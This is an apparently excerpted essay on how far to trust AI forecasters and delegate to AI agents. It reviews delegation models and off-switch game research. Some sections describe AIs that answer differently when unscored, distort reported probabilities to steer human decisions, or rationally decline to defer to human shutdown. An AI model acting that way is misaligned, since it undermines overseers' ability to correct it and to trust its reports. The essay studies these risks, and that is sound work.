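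A system's score also depends on the mix of questions. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price is within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so a system can do well on market questions mainly by matching the market on those that are nearly settled. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, while many of its clients need a probability for each of several outcomes or for a range of quantities.

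The calculation also assumes that the 50 results are independent, but forecasts about the same election or industry tend to be wrong together. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.1, 50 questions would provide about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes what may be a real case. Leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Some experts regard all these misses as one large correlated error, which might not be repeated. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly in this field. If they are right, an excellent record on elections and petrol prices is weak evidence that an AI's forecasts about AI are reliable.

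Checking probabilities for rare events takes far more data. Suppose the AI has given 1% on 50 questions and none of the events has happened. There would be a 95% chance of this result if their true frequency were 0.1%, and still a 22% chance if it were 3%. You would need about 300 such questions without an event to be 95% confident that the frequency was below 1%. Capping makes checking even harder, because a bot that never goes below 2% might give that figure to an event with one chance in 50 or one in a million.

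Records also contain few long-range forecasts, because researchers can't wait decades for the answers. Questions in the Metaculus Cup extend only about four months ahead. One forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. The systems produce long-range probabilities as readily as short-range ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one system, within five minutes, gave a 7% probability that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system gave detailed reasons, but nobody can add the forecast to a track record until 2040.

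Some questions will never resolve. For example, a forecast of how likely a recession is if a certain law passes can't be scored if the law fails. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Causal questions are harder still, because even if the law passes and a recession follows, you can't observe what would have happened without it. The institute is studying these questions with an open-source strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them check causal forecasts within the game, but we don't yet know whether skill there carries over to real policies.

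A forecasting record also can't show whether an AI behaves differently when nobody checks its answers. Suppose you are 95% confident that an AI reports its best estimate on every question, and 5% confident that it does so only when someone will score the answer. Both hypotheses make 42 successes in 50 scored questions equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your 5% doesn't change. Five thousand more scored questions wouldn't change it either. Scoring a random sample of real questions would help only if the AI couldn't tell which ones were in the sample, because then its answers couldn't depend on whether they would be checked.

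## Delegating to an AI whose values may differ

An AI with an excellent forecasting record can still make bad decisions for you if its values differ from yours. The theorems on Value and Total Trust don't cover this problem, because they combine the expert's probabilities with your utilities. An AI that acts for you may use its own utilities, and you may not know what they are.

People already delegate to agents whose interests differ from theirs. Herrmann and colleagues mention financial advisers, whose clients would rather not pay the fees, and doctors, who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. The clients and patients accept this because the advisers and doctors are better at the job. The paper names three things to weigh before delegating:

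- Accuracy is how good the agent's probabilities are.
- Value alignment is how closely the agent's goals match yours.
- Reach is which decisions the agent can face, and which options it has when it faces them.

Economists had studied delegation to biased agents, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that the classic models assume you know the agent's bias. With an AI, you may be unsure about all three factors.

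### Letting the agent decide everything

Theorem 3.4 of the paper covers such agents when they are certain of their own probabilities and utilities. You would be willing to delegate every decision to one if and only if it shares every preference between acts that you would have after learning its beliefs and values. Similarly, if the agent thinks rain is more likely than snow, you must think rain at least as likely as snow after learning its beliefs and values.

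To see why, suppose that learning the agent has a certain set of beliefs and values would make you prefer act a, but an agent who has them would choose b. You could then face a choice between two options that differ only if the agent has exactly those beliefs and values, in which case one leads to a and the other to b. An agent who has them will pick the option that leads to b, so you expect to lose by letting the agent choose. The proof therefore assumes that you might delegate choices between conditional options like these. It also assumes that an agent who is indifferent between two acts might choose either.

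Even slight misalignment is enough to fail this test. Suppose an adviser shares your beliefs and goals, except that she also earns $1 for every trade. She would make a trade that costs you 50 cents, so you shouldn't let her make every decision. But she would never make a trade that she expected to cost you more than $1. The test doesn't distinguish her from an adviser who would empty your account, because the theorem concerns only whether delegation is ever worse, not how much worse. Herrmann and colleagues think the result helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even with capable AI systems. To show that it would leave you much worse off, though, you also need to know the AI's goals and which decisions it will face.

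### Letting the agent decide about one box

The requirement is much weaker if you delegate only one kind of decision. For instance, you could let the underconfident forecaster buy tickets on rain, even though you would disagree with her about some prices after hearing her forecast. You can also accept that an agent will sometimes choose badly, as long as you expect to do better on average across the decisions likely to come up.

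In the paper's first example, a closed box is equally likely to contain a payoff of −5, 3 or 8. You can open it and receive the payoff, or leave it closed and receive nothing. The average payoff is 2, so you will open it if you decide for yourself.

An agent offers to decide for you. It will first see one of the two payoffs that are not in the box, which leaves two possibilities for the one that is. But if the agent opens the box, it also privately gains 4 or loses 3, with equal probability. It opens the box if its own expected payoff is positive. The table covers all twelve equally likely cases.

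| In the box | Agent sees | Average of the two payoffs left | You receive, if the agent gets 4 extra | You receive, if opening costs the agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1.5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12 | 11 |

If you delegate, your expected payoff is 23/12, slightly less than the 24/12 you expect from opening the box yourself. With an agent that had the same information and your values, it would be 28/12. The agent's information therefore adds 4/12 to your expected payoff, but its private interests reduce it by 5/12.

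Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that you shouldn't delegate. They use a score that subtracts gains from losses, so lower is better. They give the agent's gain as 32/12, but the gains in their table add up to 43/12. With the corrected figure, the agent scores −22/12 and you score −24/12, so their conclusion still holds.

Misaligned values do harm here only when they change the decision. If the agent got an extra 0.5 rather than 4 from opening the box, or lost 1 rather than 3, it would open the box exactly when you would want it to, and you would get the full benefit of its information.

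### A fee that reverses the verdict

In the paper's second example, a box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so you would leave it closed. An agent again sees one payoff that isn't in the box. The agent's utility for a sum of money is the square root of the amount, with a minus sign for losses, so −$400 counts as −20 and $225 as 15. It charges $50 for its services.

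| Agent sees | Your average payoff from opening | Agent's average utility from opening | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$400 | $116.67 | 10 | Opens |
| $25 | −$25 | 1.67 | Opens |
| $100 | −$50 | 0 | Declines |
| $225 | −$91.67 | −1.67 | Declines |

You should expect to lose money by delegating once you pay the $50 fee, although Herrmann and colleagues conclude that you should still delegate. The four cases are equally likely, so you expect to gain ($116.67 − $25) / 4, or about $23, before the fee and lose about $27 after it. Even if you paid only when the agent opened the box, you would expect to lose about $2, and you can get $0 by leaving the box closed. The agent's score of −700/12 in the main text does not include the fee.

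Taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so the agent opens the box after seeing $25, when you would want it to decline. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the agent is risk-averse and so protects you from the $400 loss. The example works as intended if the fee is less than about $23.

### An agent who can reach better boxes

In the third example, you and the agent have the same beliefs and values and differ only in which boxes you can reach. You can reach the first three, and the agent can reach all five. Each of you receives one box, chosen at random from those you can reach.

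| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Worth opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes |
| A2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| A3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No |
| A4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes |

You expect (2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.67, from deciding for yourself, and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) / 5, or 1.9, from delegating. The agent can find better opportunities than you can, though its judgement is no better than yours.

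This advantage can outweigh misaligned values. Suppose the agent gets an extra 4 from opening any box. It will then also open A3, which you wouldn't want, but you still expect about 1.57 from delegating. Herrmann and colleagues add that you could gain even by delegating to an agent who wanted to minimise your payoff, if its worst option were better for you than your best one.

Reach can also make delegation worse. If A4 and A5 were boxes that nobody should open, the agent's average would be 0.4, even though it would never make a mistake. An AI system's reach includes options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and situations that people wouldn't otherwise face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The system's record on decisions that people used to make is weak evidence of how it will handle these.

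For small, repeated decisions, Herrmann and colleagues suggest alternating between delegating and deciding for yourself, then gradually favouring whichever has produced better results. They don't recommend this where a single bad decision could be very harmful.

### When advice stops being evidence

You could avoid misaligned decisions by asking the agent for its information and then deciding yourself, but the agent has a stake in what you decide, so it may not answer truthfully. In the first box example, knowing which payoff the agent saw would raise your expected payoff from 24/12 to 28/12.

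If the agent gets an extra 4 from opening the box, it wants you to open it whatever it saw. If it loses 3 from opening, it wants you to open the box only if it saw −5. Suppose you know this, can't check what it saw, and ask for its advice. If it tells you to leave the box closed, you can infer that it would lose 3 from opening and saw either 3 or 8. The average payoff in those cases is 0.25, so you should still open the box. If it tells you to open the box, the average is about 2.9, so you should open it then too. Its advice therefore can't change your decision, even though it knows something useful.

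An agent that always wants the box open will recommend opening it either way, so its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* examines the opposite case, where a person reveals their preferences to an AI that is trying to satisfy them. The two want the same thing, so the person has no incentive to lie.

Rewarding an AI for accuracy helps only if the reward matters more to it than your decision does. Suppose you reward an AI according to its Brier score and will approve a project if the AI gives it at least a 50% chance of success. If the AI is 30% confident but reports 50%, its expected loss rises by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. If approval is worth slightly more than that to the AI, it will report 50% whenever its real credence is between 30% and 50%.

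The AI risks even less by distorting its forecast in the opposite direction. If it wants you to reject the project, it can report 10%, and nobody will ever find out whether the project would have succeeded. You won't find either distortion in records from forecasting contests, because no decision the AI cares about depends on its answers there.

Using an AI's probability is still safer than letting it act. You can correct the figure for overconfidence, allow for the AI's interests and apply your own utilities. You also choose only among options you know about. If the AI reports honestly, you can safely consult it even if its goals differ from yours. But you lose most of these safeguards if you approve whatever it recommends.

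### Whether the AI would defer to you

Delegation is less risky if the AI will let you overrule it, but a system that is confident in its own probabilities may have no reason to. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled an AI whose goal is to satisfy your preferences but which is uncertain what they are. It is considering an action worth U to you, where U may be negative, while switching it off is worth 0. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let you switch it off if you object.

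If you know U and never make mistakes, you will allow the action exactly when U is positive. The AI therefore compares

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

value of not waiting = max(E[U], 0)

The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. The AI expects a better outcome if it waits, just as someone offered free evidence does.

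Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with an AI assistant deciding whether to book you an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to you is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. If it books without asking, it expects a value of 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance you will agree to a booking worth 30 on average, so it expects 18. Even an assistant that is 90% sure you want the hotel should ask. If it thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, it expects 40 from booking at once and 40.5 from asking.

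The result changes if you might make a mistake. An AI that is certain of your preferences gains nothing by waiting, and it expects to lose if there is any chance that you will overrule it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always bad. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, they point out, shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For an AI whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

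incentive to wait = σ² × E[h′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(you overrule it)

Here h(U) is the probability that you allow an action worth U, and its slope h′ is how strongly your decision responds to the action's true worth. "Overrule" means going against the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to wait if it is less certain, or if your decisions follow your interests more closely. It has less reason to wait if it expects the action to matter a lot and thinks you are likely to overrule it.

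Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI with no idea what you want isn't much use. The authors also acknowledge that in their model the AI can learn about your preferences only from you. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When each side knows something

The original game assumes that you know everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an AI may rightly refuse to wait even for a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

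In their example, an AI has written code to delete some files. You know whether your computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for your approval, you should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4, or 1.75. If the AI could tell you which code it had written, you could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2.

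Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer to you without loss if it knows nothing useful that you don't. In the reverse case, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving you more information can make the AI defer less often, even though the extra information never lowers the best payoff the two of you can achieve. A designer who wants an AI to defer therefore can't assume that keeping people better informed will be enough.

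### Neth's objections

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even the original result depends on assumptions that real AI systems may not meet, including that the AI values learning. Good's theorem on free evidence assumes that a reasoner maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditioning. An AI designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or to use imprecise probabilities, may prefer not to learn what you think. Exact conditioning is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible AI should allow that it may update badly. Neth has shown elsewhere that any such doubt makes it rational in some situations to refuse free information.

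His other objection is that the AI may not learn your real preferences. It might mishear you, or you might be lying or deceiving yourself. Suppose your answer about the hotel is wrong with probability ε, whatever your preference. For the assistant that is 90% sure you want the hotel, the value of asking is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation gives a very different limit for the less confident assistant.

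| What the assistant thinks the hotel is worth to you | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if you never err | Error rate above which it won't defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

If you give the wrong answer 5% of the time, the first assistant will defer to you but the second won't. The second would still value hearing your answer if it were free to ignore it. At an error rate of 2%, it would expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 even after you said no. Neth concludes that an AI can value information about your preferences without being willing to defer to you, because deferring means giving up the option of overruling you.

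One response is that an AI shouldn't defer to someone who is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that the assistant is rational given its prior, but says this is reassuring only if the prior is reasonable. The game was meant to keep people safe even if designers couldn't specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. People would want an AI to ask before permanently turning the sky orange, even if it were confident in the plan.

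Another response is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people send misleading signals often enough for the problem to arise in practice. The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* partly defends the approach against a similar earlier objection from Ryan Carey. Any method can fail if designers implement it wrongly, so what matters is how easily this one fails. The hotel example suggests that a small error rate is enough to make a confident AI stop deferring.

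*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that an AI will stay under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. This uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. The paper also notes that people can look less rational than they are, because someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. An AI that treats this as error will have less reason to defer to them. The authors suggest letting people say that they can't compare the options.

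They also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over success at any task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly ranks deference and access to the off switch above truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and claims to prove that such an agent accepts correction even when it and the human see different things. An AI with these priorities would stop when told, even if it didn't believe your judgement was better than its own. But it would also obey mistaken instructions to stop, such as the toddler's in the self-driving car.
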